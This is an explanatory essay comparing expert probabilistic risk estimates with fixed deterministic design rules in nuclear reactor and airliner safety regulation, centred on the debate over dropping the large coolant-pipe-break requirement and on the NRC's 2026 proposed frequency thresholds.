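# Setting Safety Thresholds: Expert Risk Estimates versus Fixed Design Rules

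## Risk thresholds, design rules and expert estimates

A safety regulator can control a dangerous technology by naming failures that it must survive, or by limiting how often it may cause a given harm. The two methods sometimes conflict. US rules require a nuclear power plant to survive the instant, complete severing of its largest coolant pipe, yet specialists put the frequency of such a break at less than one in 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* used five in a million per year, or one in 200,000 reactor-years, for all large pipe breaks combined in its model of an example plant. Owners must still install and maintain equipment to cope with such a break.

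Estimates can also give a regulator more accidents to consider. In the same study, the staff chose accidents for the example plant by their estimated frequency instead of taking them from the existing list. The new list left out some rare combinations of failures that plants must currently withstand, but it included station blackouts, in which a plant loses its alternating-current power, and disturbances after which the reactor fails to shut down.

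### The basic terms

A *design rule* is a deterministic requirement that the plant survive a named failure, regardless of that failure's probability. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, likewise distinguishes deterministic rules, which ignore an event's probability, from risk-informed rules, which weigh probability and consequence together. A plant's *design basis* is the set of failures that conservative analysis must show it can withstand, of which a severed pipe is the best-known example.

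Regulators began with design rules because nobody in the 1950s could calculate how often a reactor would fail. Engineers instead made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and designed for those. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the first method for estimating the overall risk of a US reactor dates to 1975.

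A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from older industries to advise AI companies. One comes from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

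To check whether a plant meets a risk threshold, analysts use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines the frequency of an initial failure with the chances that successive protections fail. For example, a fire could destroy the cables of two redundant safety systems at once. If, to use invented figures, a plant has one fire in ten years, one fire in 50 is large enough to do damage, and one in 20 of those starts where both sets of cables run, the frequency of such fires is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 10,000 per year. The analyst then multiplies this frequency by the chance that any remaining protection also fails.

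Records can supply the first of those three numbers, but the other two rest largely on judgment. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way of getting such judgments, with uncertainty ranges, from specialists when there is too little data. A regulator might ask a panel of metallurgists how often they expect a pipe of a given size to break, and how far off their estimates could be.

*Defense in depth* means using several successive protections so that safety does not depend on any one. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) give the example of a ship, which is less likely to lose all power with four reasonably reliable engines than with one superb engine, and less likely still if the four are of different types. In a reactor, the barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the walls of the cooling system, and the containment, a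 strong building that encloses both. Drouin and colleagues also found that NRC documents had used the term "defense in depth" inconsistently for decades.

Part of the inconsistency is a real disagreement between two views, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical advisers to the NRC, described in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). Structuralists require another barrier behind every barrier in case it fails, regardless of the odds, while rationalists require extra layers only to make up for errors and gaps in the risk estimate. The committee noted that the rationalist view, taken to its logical conclusion, could conceivably allow a reactor with no containment.

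### Reading a very small frequency

A frequency means little without its unit. One in a billion per flight-hour is equivalent to three in a million per year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. At an accident frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one accident per century on average, and about a one-in-three chance of at least one accident in 40 years.

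The other difficulty is that experts who are honest about rare events give a range of frequencies, and a regulator has to pick one point in it to compare with the limit. The true frequency is equally likely to be above or below the median, and it has a 95 percent chance of not exceeding the 95th percentile. The mean is the average of the candidate values, weighted by plausibility, and a few high values can pull it far above the median. Suppose ten values are equally plausible, nine of them one in a million and the tenth one in 10,000. The median is one in a million, but the mean is about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the single highest value.

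Analysts often describe this kind of uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, a bell curve drawn over the logarithm of the frequency. If σ measures the width of the curve, the 95th percentile is the median times e^(1.645σ) and the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2). With the median held at one in a million per year, widening the uncertainty has this effect:

| 95th percentile ÷ median | 95th percentile (per million years) | Mean (per million years) |
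| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |

With a threshold of one in 100,000 per year, or ten per million years, the estimate in the third row passes if judged by its median or, narrowly, its mean, but fails if judged by its 95th percentile. In the fourth row the mean fails too, although the experts' central estimate is the same. Choosing a statistic is therefore a decision about safety, and the NRC has not always chosen the same one. The Commission adopted mean estimates for its safety goals. In the 2007 feasibility study, its staff excluded a chain of failures only if the 95th percentile of the chain's frequency was below one in ten million per year.

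### Where the American numbers come from

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the advisory committee urged the NRC to adopt numerical safety goals for US reactors. In 1986, after a trial period, the Commission settled on a policy whose first principle was that nuclear power should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals. The Commission turned this principle into two limits. For an average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

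Checking a plant against those limits directly is laborious, because the analyst must follow radioactive material out of the building, through the weather and into the population, and the results grow less certain at each step. The NRC therefore uses two stand-ins. *Core damage frequency* is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the fuel. *Large early release frequency* counts only accidents in which a great deal of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate effectively. An appendix to NRC's feasibility study has the arithmetic that connects them to the health limits:

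| | Prompt death | Death from cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary risk per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 percent of it | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Stand-in threshold per reactor-year | Large early release: 1 in 100,000 | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that a given neighbor dies if it happens | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Resulting risk per year | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

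The multiplication is right, and both results fall below their limits, by a factor of somewhat under two for prompt death and five for cancer. The weakest inputs are the chances of death in the fourth row, which both come from a risk study of one plant, Surry in Virginia. The staff erred toward pessimism by assuming a large hole in the containment in both cases and by taking the cancer figure from the high end of its range because it was very uncertain.

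Worked backward from the cancer limit alone, the same arithmetic would allow core damage once in 2,000 reactor-years, so the figure of one in 10,000 cannot have come from this calculation. The advisory committee had already proposed that figure in 1980 as a goal for large-scale melting of the fuel. It also wanted a separate limit on releases because it doubted that anyone could show, with high confidence, a melt frequency much lower than that, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. The Commission put one in 10,000 into its 1983 trial policy, left it out of the final policy in 1986, and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The release figure is closer to a derivation, since NRC staff proposed it in 1997 as the value needed to meet the prompt-death limit.

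The 1986 policy also suggested a third guideline, that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define the term. According to NRC's history of the goals, the staff tried for several years to define it, concluded that any definition they chose would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits, and in 1993 got permission to stop.

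The health limits cover only deaths. They set no limit on contaminated land, although NRC staff later cited Chernobyl as evidence of how much that matters. The 1983 version also expressly left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk. The Commission said in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and White wrote in 2024 that US regulators had consistently used them to inform decisions rather than as requirements. American reactor owners have had to satisfy the design rules even when a plant's estimated risk was low.

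### Two levels instead of one

British regulators use two limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The American advisers proposed a similar pair in 1980, an upper limit and a lower goal, but the 1986 policy has only goals.

Between the two British levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains the legal test. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of a further safety measure, and may decline the measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten, so an operator could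 not refuse a measure that averts £1 million of harm unless it cost more than about £10 million. The lower, "broadly acceptable" level works more as a target for designers. In *Review of PSA Results*, EDF Energy compared its risk estimates for a new reactor with regulatory objectives set at that level to help support its safety case.

The British and American figures are best compared by the risk to individuals, where the two countries are close. The US limits of five in ten million for prompt death and two in a million for cancer are on either side of Britain's one in a million. The figure of one in 10,000 is not comparable, because in Britain it is the annual risk of death at which a plant becomes unacceptable, while in the United States it is a benchmark for damage to the fuel, which in most cases would kill nobody outside the plant.

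ONR does not apply this numerical framework to security. An intelligent adversary plans around the defenses, and ONR does not think numerical risk estimates can capture that behavior.

### Likelihood, acceptable risk and acceptable doubt

Arguments about design rules often confuse how likely a failure is with how much risk is acceptable. The likelihood of failure is a question of fact, and pipe specialists are the right people to ask. The advisory committee in 1980 called setting limits on acceptable risk a mainly social and political task, and metallurgists have no special standing in it. If a panel lowers its estimate of pipe breaks by a factor of ten, that does not change how much risk is acceptable.

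The third question, which people tend to overlook, is how much uncertainty in the estimate is acceptable. Two regulators can agree that the best estimate is one in a million and that the limit should be one in 100,000, yet disagree about relaxing the rule, because one requires only the mean to be below the limit and the other also requires the 95th percentile to be below it. In 1999 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards treated this as a separate policy choice. It proposed three tests for a reactor, covering core damage frequency, large early release frequency, and the uncertainty in the release figure. A design that passed the first two but failed the third would need, for example, a better containment or a release frequency so low that the remaining uncertainty mattered less.

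This approach works only for uncertainty that analysts can quantify. Risk models at the time left out damage to equipment from fire smoke, for example. The committee would prescribe barriers to address such omissions, so even a rationalist approach includes some design rules.

Regulators and their critics have taken four main positions on what to do when an expert risk estimate and a fixed design rule disagree. Some would keep the rule regardless of the estimate, some would use the estimate to set the rule, and some would start from the estimate and add a margin for uncertainty. Others refuse to rely on very small probabilities at all, because the analysis behind them is more likely to be wrong than the failure is to happen.

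## The case for keeping the design rule whatever the estimate says

American reactor regulation began with a structuralist approach. A paper attached to the 1999 letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes the method as repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" If the fuel cladding fails, the walls of the cooling system should hold the radioactive material. If a pipe in that system breaks, emergency pumps should keep the fuel covered. There should also be a containment in case the pumps fail, and a plan for evacuating people nearby in case the containment fails.

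Structuralists also want balance among the layers, so that a plant cannot make up for a weak containment with very good pumps. A containment that fails in about half of core-damage accidents is generally good enough to meet the US goal for prompt deaths, by the advisory committee's figures, if the reactor damages its core once in 10,000 years. Structuralists consider such a containment hardly a barrier, however rarely the plant needs it. NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* reports that when the Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, individual commissioners' separate views included a call for a much stricter standard, under which containments would fail in fewer than one in 100 severe accidents.

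### The large-pipe-break rule

The main coolant pipes of a pressurized-water reactor are about 30 inches across. If one broke in two, the water would flash to steam and escape from both broken ends while radioactive decay kept heating the fuel. Emergency cooling would have to get water back to the fuel before the cladding failed.

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had to decide how large a break this equipment must handle. Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*, argue for dropping the resulting rule, but they consider the original decision appropriately cautious. Engineers had a limited understanding of how pipes fracture and almost no operating experience to learn from. The commission therefore assumed the worst pipe failure it could imagine, reasoning that a plant able to survive it could survive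 any realistic one.

The commission's staff did not expect such a break. In testimony for public hearings in December 1971, they called serious accidents "highly unlikely", given careful construction and protective systems. They wanted emergency cooling anyway, because even excellent design and thorough checking would be imperfect. The rule was never based on a high estimate of the chance of a pipe break, so a structuralist can fairly say a new, lower estimate does not refute it.

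The commission issued the rule in January 1974. It requires a reactor's owner to analyze a range of pipe breaks, up to a complete break in the largest pipe, and show that the cladding stays below 2,200°F (1,204°C), that no more than 17 percent of its thickness oxidizes at any point, and that water can still cool the core afterward. The temperature and oxidation limits are meant to keep the fuel pellets in their separate rods, because a heap of loose pellets would be hard to cool.

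The analysis must also assume that the plant has lost outside power and that one further component fails. Engineers call this last assumption the *single-failure criterion*. Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators, each running its own set of pumps. If the pipe severs, the grid is down, and one diesel does not start, the pumps on the other diesel must cool the core alone.

If, to use invented figures, the break happens on average once every 100,000 years, the grid is down at that moment one time in 100, and a diesel fails to start one time in 50, then all three happen together once every 500 million years. An analyst working from frequencies would probably ignore that combination. Under the rule, scenarios like this one help determine how fast the diesels must start, how quickly valves must move and how many tanks of emergency water the plant needs.

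### Why an estimate alone should not remove it

The structuralist argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can check an estimate of a very rare failure against experience.
2. A plant built to survive an extreme failure can also survive others that nobody listed.
3. Inspectors can verify compliance with a fixed rule, and owners cannot easily argue it down.
4. Therefore an estimate alone should not remove the rule.

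The estimate is hard to check mainly because reactors have not run for long enough. Weaver and colleagues count more than 20,000 reactor-years worldwide without a complete severing of a main coolant pipe. For 20,000 reactor-years with no such break, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 3 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. That is 15 times the specialists' upper figure of one in 100,000. Lowering the bound to that figure would take 300,000 reactor-years without a break, or 750 years for a fleet of 400 reactors.

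Any lower figure has to come from a model and depends heavily on what the model includes. Weaver and colleagues cite studies that put the chance of a break from growing cracks at between one in a trillion and one in ten trillion per reactor-year. For breaks caused by earthquakes, conservative scenarios gave between one in ten million and one in a million, so including earthquakes raises the estimate by a factor of at least 100,000. The crack studies from before 1989 also left out stress corrosion cracking, in which stressed metal slowly cracks in a corrosive environment. From late 2021, the French operator EDF found such cracking in pipes connected to the main cooling system at six or more reactors.

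Besides the absence of breaks, Weaver and colleagues cite an international database of more than 5,100 lesser pipe failures. They argue that the ductile steel in these pipes cracks slowly and leaks long before it could sever. EDF's inspectors found the French cracks while the pipes were still intact. This is evidence about the early stages of a break, and it makes the first premise less absolute than structuralists would like.

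But it assumes that somebody inspects the pipes. At the Surry plant in Virginia in 1986, corrosion thinned the wall of an 18-inch pipe from half an inch to as little as a twentieth of an inch before the pipe burst and killed four workers. At Mihama in Japan in 2004, a 22-inch pipe burst and killed five people after its wall had thinned from 10 millimeters to 1.4 over 28 years without adequate inspection. Both were carbon-steel pipes outside the main cooling system, so these failures are weak evidence of how often the tougher main pipes would break. But they show that easily detectable damage can go undetected for decades.

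The best-documented case of a plant's margins covering a hazard nobody had listed involves the fuel. In the early 1980s, experiments showed that used fuel can crumble during a loss-of-coolant accident and settle where the cladding has ballooned, which concentrates heat there. The people who wrote the 1974 rule did not know this. The NRC later investigated and found that the pessimistic assumptions in the rule's calculation method more than offset the extra heat.

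The margins in a bounding rule give some protection against surprises, but nobody can know in advance how much. Research that began in 1997 found that cladding can become brittle even when it stays within the rule's temperature and oxidation limits. A 2006 test in Norway used fuel that had produced about 50 percent more energy per ton than the NRC allows. Over 40 percent of the fuel was close to powder, and a large amount escaped through the burst cladding.

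This history bears on the licensing reforms that the NRC proposed on July 1, 2026, as Nuclear News reported in *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The reforms would let owners analyze the largest breaks with realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. The NRC expects this to eliminate or greatly reduce the calculated amount of fuel that escapes from the rods. A structuralist would object that the fuel itself would behave as before. Owners could also use the new freedom to run fuel for longer, which makes it prone to crumbling.

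An inspector can time how quickly a diesel generator starts and count the pumps, but no inspection can show that a pipe will break once in 100,000 years rather than once in 10,000. This matters partly because the owner, who often supplies the analysis, benefits from a low estimate. Weaver and colleagues estimate that protecting against such a break costs hundreds of millions of dollars per reactor over its life. The incentive can affect the result even if everyone is honest, because five defensible choices that each lower the estimate by a factor of 1.6 together lower it about tenfold.

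Owners also use calculations to show that they comply with the design rule, since they can't sever a 30-inch pipe just to measure the cladding temperature, and this weakens the premise. Still, laboratories can test how hot cladding behaves in steam, but not a frequency of one in 100,000 years.

Under this conclusion, a regulator could still drop a failure from the list on physical grounds, for instance because a new design doesn't have the pipe in question.

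### The same idea in aircraft

Regulators of large aircraft use a design rule and a risk threshold together. US regulation 25.1309 and its European equivalent, CS 25.1309, cover most systems on an airliner. Their strictest requirements apply to "catastrophic" failures, meaning those that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable" (the risk threshold) and must not result from any single failure (the design rule).

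*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance to manufacturers on both requirements, interprets "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion per flight-hour or less. It also tells designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". The single-failure rule came first. The FAA added numbers in 1982, when aircraft systems were becoming more complex, to supplement engineering judgment. It still considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable.

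An example shows why a regulator might want both a risk threshold and a design rule. Suppose a manufacturer calculates that a vital part will fail once in ten billion flight-hours. That is ten times better than the threshold, but the rule still forbids the aircraft from depending on that part alone. The rule permits a design in which either of two independent parts can do the job, each failing once in 100,000 hours, although the chance that both fail in the same hour is also one in ten billion.

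The paired parts have the same calculated risk as the single part, but the evidence for it is much better. By the same arithmetic as for the pipes, 300,000 flight-hours without a failure would support the claimed rate for each of the paired parts, while the single part would need 30 billion. The manufacturer must still show that the two parts fail independently, because the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless they are shown to be independent.

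As an exception to the aviation rule, a manufacturer may disregard a single failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen. The FAA does not allow probabilistic methods in making that judgment, so the exception closely fits the structuralist conclusion.

Counting failures works badly when a part can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a main part fails once in 500 million hours, and its backup fails silently and is out of action half the time. The combined probability is one in a billion per hour, so the design meets the threshold, and it takes two failures to lose the aircraft. Yet on half its flights, the backup has already failed and one more failure would be enough. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the US rule, the FAA acknowledged that its regulations did not prevent it from certifying aircraft with hidden failures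 of this kind. It attributed some past accidents and incidents partly to weak standards for hidden failures.

Since September 2024, designers have had to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, and otherwise minimize how long they stay hidden. The only exemption is for systems that meet the probability limits even if the hidden failure has already happened. There are further conditions when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

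- adding more protection is impractical;
- once a hidden failure is present, the remaining chance of catastrophe is about one in 100,000 per flight-hour or less;
- the hidden failures that could combine with any one further failure have a total probability of no more than one in 1,000.

The backup that doesn't work half the time exceeds the last of these limits by a factor of 500. The two numerical limits multiply to one in 100 million, ten times the overall threshold of one in a billion, so the design must also meet that threshold. European regulators had adopted nearly the same requirements in 2020.

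The same revision also relaxed a design rule. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forward to slow an aircraft after landing, and the old US rule required an aircraft to stay controllable if one deployed in flight. Manufacturers may now assume that such a deployment would be fatal and show instead that it is extremely improbable. The FAA had already accepted this approach for many designs. So aviation regulators sometimes accept a probability estimate in place of a requirement that the aircraft survive a particular failure. Even then, the manufacturer must show that no single failure could deploy the reverser.

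### What fixed rules get wrong

The paper attached to the committee's 1999 letter concedes that design rules missed some significant accidents until analysts began to model whole plants. Its example is the interfacing-systems loss-of-coolant accident, in which the valves between the high-pressure cooling system and a low-pressure one fail, and the weaker pipes burst outside the containment. The reactor loses its coolant and the protection of its containment at the same time, which anyone who considers the barriers one by one can easily miss.

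Structuralists can reply that regulators should use risk models to add requirements but not to remove them. When a model reveals a new path to an accident, engineers can confirm it by checking the drawings for the valves and the weak pipe. They have no similar way to confirm that a known path is negligible. The drawback is that rules accumulate. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained in 1999 of "seemingly arbitrary appeals" to defense in depth, which had held up changes such as new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes.

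Another objection is that a rule about an extreme failure can make a plant worse at handling ordinary ones. The reactor at Three Mile Island lost coolant through a relief valve that had stuck open, which leaks far less than a severed main pipe. The NRC argues in its 2026 proposal that some owners could adjust their equipment to handle smaller, more likely breaks better if they no longer had to meet the requirements for the largest one. The 1974 rule also covers small breaks, but a plant can comply with it for every break size and still have diesel generators and valves timed for the largest.

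The structuralist's best answer is to change those settings and keep the ability to survive the full break. The NRC's proposal partly does this. For the largest breaks, owners would no longer have to assume a loss of outside power or a further failure, and they could count on equipment that does not meet the strictest quality standards. They would still have to show that the plant could cope. The effect on safety would depend on how owners used this freedom, since the NRC acknowledges that some changes, such as running a reactor at higher power, could increase the overall risk.

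Structuralists have more trouble explaining when a plant has enough protection. The 1999 paper found no reliable way to decide this in either school of thought. The single-failure criterion settles the matter by convention, requiring designers to assume only one failure besides the pipe break. But two common failures together can be more likely than one rare failure, and a rule that only counts failures cannot account for that.

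## The case for letting the estimate set the rule

Rationalists calculate how much protection is enough. The paper attached to the 1999 letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes their method in three steps. The regulator first sets numerical limits, such as one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Analysts then model the whole plant to see whether it meets them. Finally, they look at the uncertainties, especially anything the model may have left out, and add protection to compensate.

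The large pipe break shows the appeal of letting the estimate set the rule. The NRC staff's 2007 figure is five breaks in a million reactor-years. If emergency cooling failed in one break out of 100, breaks would damage the core five times in 100 million reactor-years, which is 0.05 percent of the one-in-10,000 benchmark. Even with no emergency cooling for such breaks, the rate of core damage from them would be only 5 percent of the benchmark.

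Electrical faults are far more common. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), a transcript from July, an NRC official estimates that a bus feeding safety equipment is lost about once in 1,000 reactor-years. If the rest of the plant also failed to prevent core damage one time in 100, this fault would damage the core 200 times as often as the pipe break. A rationalist would therefore spend any additional money on the electrical system first.

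This argument depends on the estimate of five in a million. If breaks were 20 times as likely, a plant with no emergency cooling for them would reach the risk benchmark from this type of accident alone. Rationalists therefore need a rule for handling uncertain estimates as well as a limit on risk.

### Limits on uncertainty

The advisory committee wrote its letter because it thought officials were using defense in depth to block changes that risk analysis supported. It complained about the leak limits for steam generator tubes and about delays to rules for software-based control systems. It also thought the NRC had been too cautious about matching quality-assurance requirements to the importance of the equipment. The attached paper adds that regulators had reacted more aggressively when a risk model revealed a gap in safety than when it revealed an unnecessary requirement.

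The committee wanted a justification, as quantitative as possible, of why the plant needs each extra layer and how much of it would be enough. The committee's separate limit on uncertainty would make this possible. That limit could be looser for designs with lower estimated risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that large early releases must stay below ten per million reactor-years. One design has a mean estimate of eight per million and a 95th percentile three times as high, at 24 per million. Another has a mean of 0.1 per million and a 95th percentile 30 times as high, at three per million. The second estimate is proportionally much more uncertain, but the first design needs another layer of protection because its 95th percentile exceeds the limit.

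Under this approach, prescriptive rules belong where the model is weakest. For example, estimates of how often fires destroy the cables of redundant systems rest largely on judgment, so the committee would prescribe strict controls and periodic inspections to prevent such fires.

Letting the estimate set the rule is difficult when the model leaves some errors unquantified. The committee suggested limiting only the quantified uncertainty and making that limit strict enough to allow for the rest. But nobody can calculate how large that allowance should be, and the committee acknowledged that setting the limits would take considerable judgment. A rationalist regulator still needs some caution that it can't justify by calculation, although it can at least put a number on that caution and apply it to every plant.

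In the attached paper, Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers proposed keeping structuralist requirements at the top level, with separate goals for preventing core damage and containing releases, and using the rationalist approach for the details below. They did not recommend moving to full rationalism immediately, but thought it would provide the stronger theoretical basis once risk models could adequately treat most of the phenomena that matter.

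### The proposal to drop the large pipe break

In January 2026, Weaver and colleagues argued that the evidence on pipes was already good enough, and recommended that the NRC remove the large pipe break from the design basis by a general rule. The NRC had recently drafted guidance that would instead grant exemptions plant by plant, with compensating measures. Weaver and colleagues considered ordinary inspections and leak detection sufficient.

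Three of the five authors worked at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and the other two used to work there. They wrote the study for the Department of Energy and used AI assistants to help review literature, organize the document and refine the text. Of the 27 reviewers they thank by name, 18 worked for reactor owners, reactor makers, or the industry's research institute and trade association. None worked for the NRC. Most of the reviewers therefore worked for companies that would benefit from the study's conclusion, or for organizations whose members would, though this does not make the argument wrong.

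The study's main evidence is the record of 20,000 reactor-years without a severed main pipe. If breaks happen at a steady rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3 ÷ T, or 3 ÷ 20,000 per reactor-year.

| Upper bound on the break rate, per reactor-year | Reactor-years needed without a break |
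| --- | --- |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 20,000 (the present record) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

Even the first row overstates the relevant experience, because its 20,000 reactor-years include reactors that have no such pipe, such as the gas-cooled reactors that account for most of Britain's 1,668 reactor-years. The international pipe-failure database that the study cites covers 12,505 reactor-years, which would give a bound of 2.4 in 10,000. The record also contains little data on very old pipes. The average US reactor is about 42 years old, and Weaver and colleagues call long-term aging potentially the most significant gap in knowledge, particularly for plants that run beyond 80 years.

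The record shows that large breaks are uncommon, but it fits a rate of one in 100,000 almost as well as one in a trillion. The lower crack estimates are more than 100 million times smaller than the bound from the record, and that difference has to come from models and judgment.

### How a pipe would break

The physical argument, that a cracked pipe leaks long before it could sever, is better than the statistical one. Engineers call this behavior *leak-before-break*. In the tough stainless steels that Weaver and colleagues describe, stress corrosion cracks grow by at most about a hundred-millionth of a millimeter per second, or about one millimeter every three years, so inspectors have many chances to find a crack before the pipe leaks.

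In its guidance, the NRC has historically expected pressurized-water reactors to be able to detect an unidentified leak of about one gallon per minute. Modern instruments can detect leaks of 0.05 to 0.5 gallons per minute. Weaver and colleagues expect that even if operators ignored the leak, the crack would open gradually, in the shape of a fish's mouth. That would release water more slowly, and through a smaller hole, than the instant, clean break in the 1974 rule.

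A structuralist could accept much of this, since it gives a physical reason, which laboratories can test, for treating instant severance as unrealistic. A newer computer model, developed jointly by the NRC and the industry's research institute, does include stress corrosion cracking, and some of its runs still give about one break in a trillion reactor-years. Those results assume the plant has inspection and leak-detection programs.

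Earthquakes are harder to fit into the argument, because a pipe may break before it has time to leak. A 1984 study cited by Weaver and colleagues found that an earthquake could be more likely to break a pipe indirectly, by bringing down the heavy supports that hold the equipment and pipes in place. Weaver and colleagues reply that these supports must be designed for earthquakes in US plants, and that inspections after the 2011 Fukushima accident generally found substantial margin.

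They also cite two earthquakes in 2011 that exceeded design values. At North Anna in Virginia, safety equipment stayed within its functional limits. At Fukushima Daiichi, inspectors found no pipe failures from shaking in Units 5 and 6. They could not fully inspect Units 1 to 3 after the tsunami and explosions, but instrument readings suggest that those pipes survived too. These cases show that a plant can be stronger than its design requires, but they do not come close to showing that earthquakes break a main pipe less than once in a million reactor-years.

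### What the precedents cover

The NRC has accepted leak-before-break for the main coolant loops of almost all US pressurized-water reactors. If an owner shows that cracks would leak detectably before the pipe could fail, the owner can leave out some of the hardware that protects against a break, such as restraints that stop a severed pipe from whipping around and shields against water jets. The NRC has not accepted leak-before-break for the main cooling pipes of boiling-water reactors, because their welds have a history of stress corrosion cracking.

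Germany began developing a similar approach, called *break preclusion*, in the late 1970s. Its 1981 guidelines replaced the full break with a leak of 10 percent of the pipe's cross-section in calculating forces on structures. Weaver and colleagues call this a comprehensive alternative, but the German passage they quote drops the full break only for "the calculation of reaction and jet forces", not for sizing the emergency pumps and tanks. The American precedent has the same limit, which is why the study calls for the NRC to change the 1974 cooling rule as well.

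France is a closer precedent. According to the study, its regulator accepts break preclusion for the EPR, a newer pressurized-water design, which removes full breaks of the main coolant and steam pipes from the design basis. The EPR's designers can choose materials, weld locations and inspection access with this in mind from the start, while the operator of an older plant has to justify break preclusion for pipes that are already installed.

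Weaver and colleagues also point out that German plants ran under break preclusion for almost four decades with no documented loss of safety. That is weak evidence, because no reactor anywhere has had a main coolant pipe sever, including those that kept the full protection.

### What dropping the break would save

The study's cost figures are order-of-magnitude estimates from limited public data. For a new plant, the largest cost is the pipe restraints and jet shields, at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the AP1000, a recent American design, already omits the pipe restraints, partly by relying on leak-before-break. A builder can therefore get much of that saving without removing the large break from the cooling rule. The study's cost table lists the extra emergency cooling capacity at tens of millions, but its text gives a range up to hundreds of millions.

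Owners of existing plants have already paid for the equipment, so their largest benefit would be permission to run at higher power. In the study's example of a large pressurized-water reactor, the calculated cladding temperature reaches 1,870°F in the largest break and 1,167°F in a small one, against the limit of 2,200°F. If the large break no longer limited the plant's power, a 1,000-megawatt reactor could produce 5 percent more power and earn about $20 million more per year. Weaver and colleagues value the extra earnings at $212 million over 20 years, discounted at 7 percent.

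The arithmetic is right, but it counts revenue and leaves out the cost of the extra fuel and any new equipment. The safety benefit is also uncertain. Weaver and colleagues suggest that owners could spend the savings on aging equipment or cybersecurity, but they also list returning money to shareholders. The rationalist case for moving resources to larger risks is much stronger if the regulator makes sure that owners do so.

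### The thresholds proposed in 2026

A regulator who lets estimates set the rules should fix the cut-off before seeing the estimates. Weaver and colleagues cite one in 10,000 per year as the lower edge of the design basis for some newer reactors, and mention cut-offs for a "non-credible" event from one in 100,000 down to one in ten million. They estimate the chance of a break caused by an earthquake at between one in ten million and one in a million, which is below the highest "non-credible" cut-off but not clearly below the lowest.

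The NRC is now trying to settle on one set of numbers. Section 5(h) of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs it to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the proposal of July 2026, would add definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events to the regulations. The numbers are in a separate draft guide, DG-1454. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes them as follows:

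| Frequency of the initial failure, per reactor-year | Category | Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Design-basis event | Conservative methods, to show that safety-grade equipment can cope |
| From 1 in a million to just under 1 in 10,000 | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic methods, which can also count on ordinary equipment |
| Below 1 in a million | Non-credible event | None, unless another regulation requires it |

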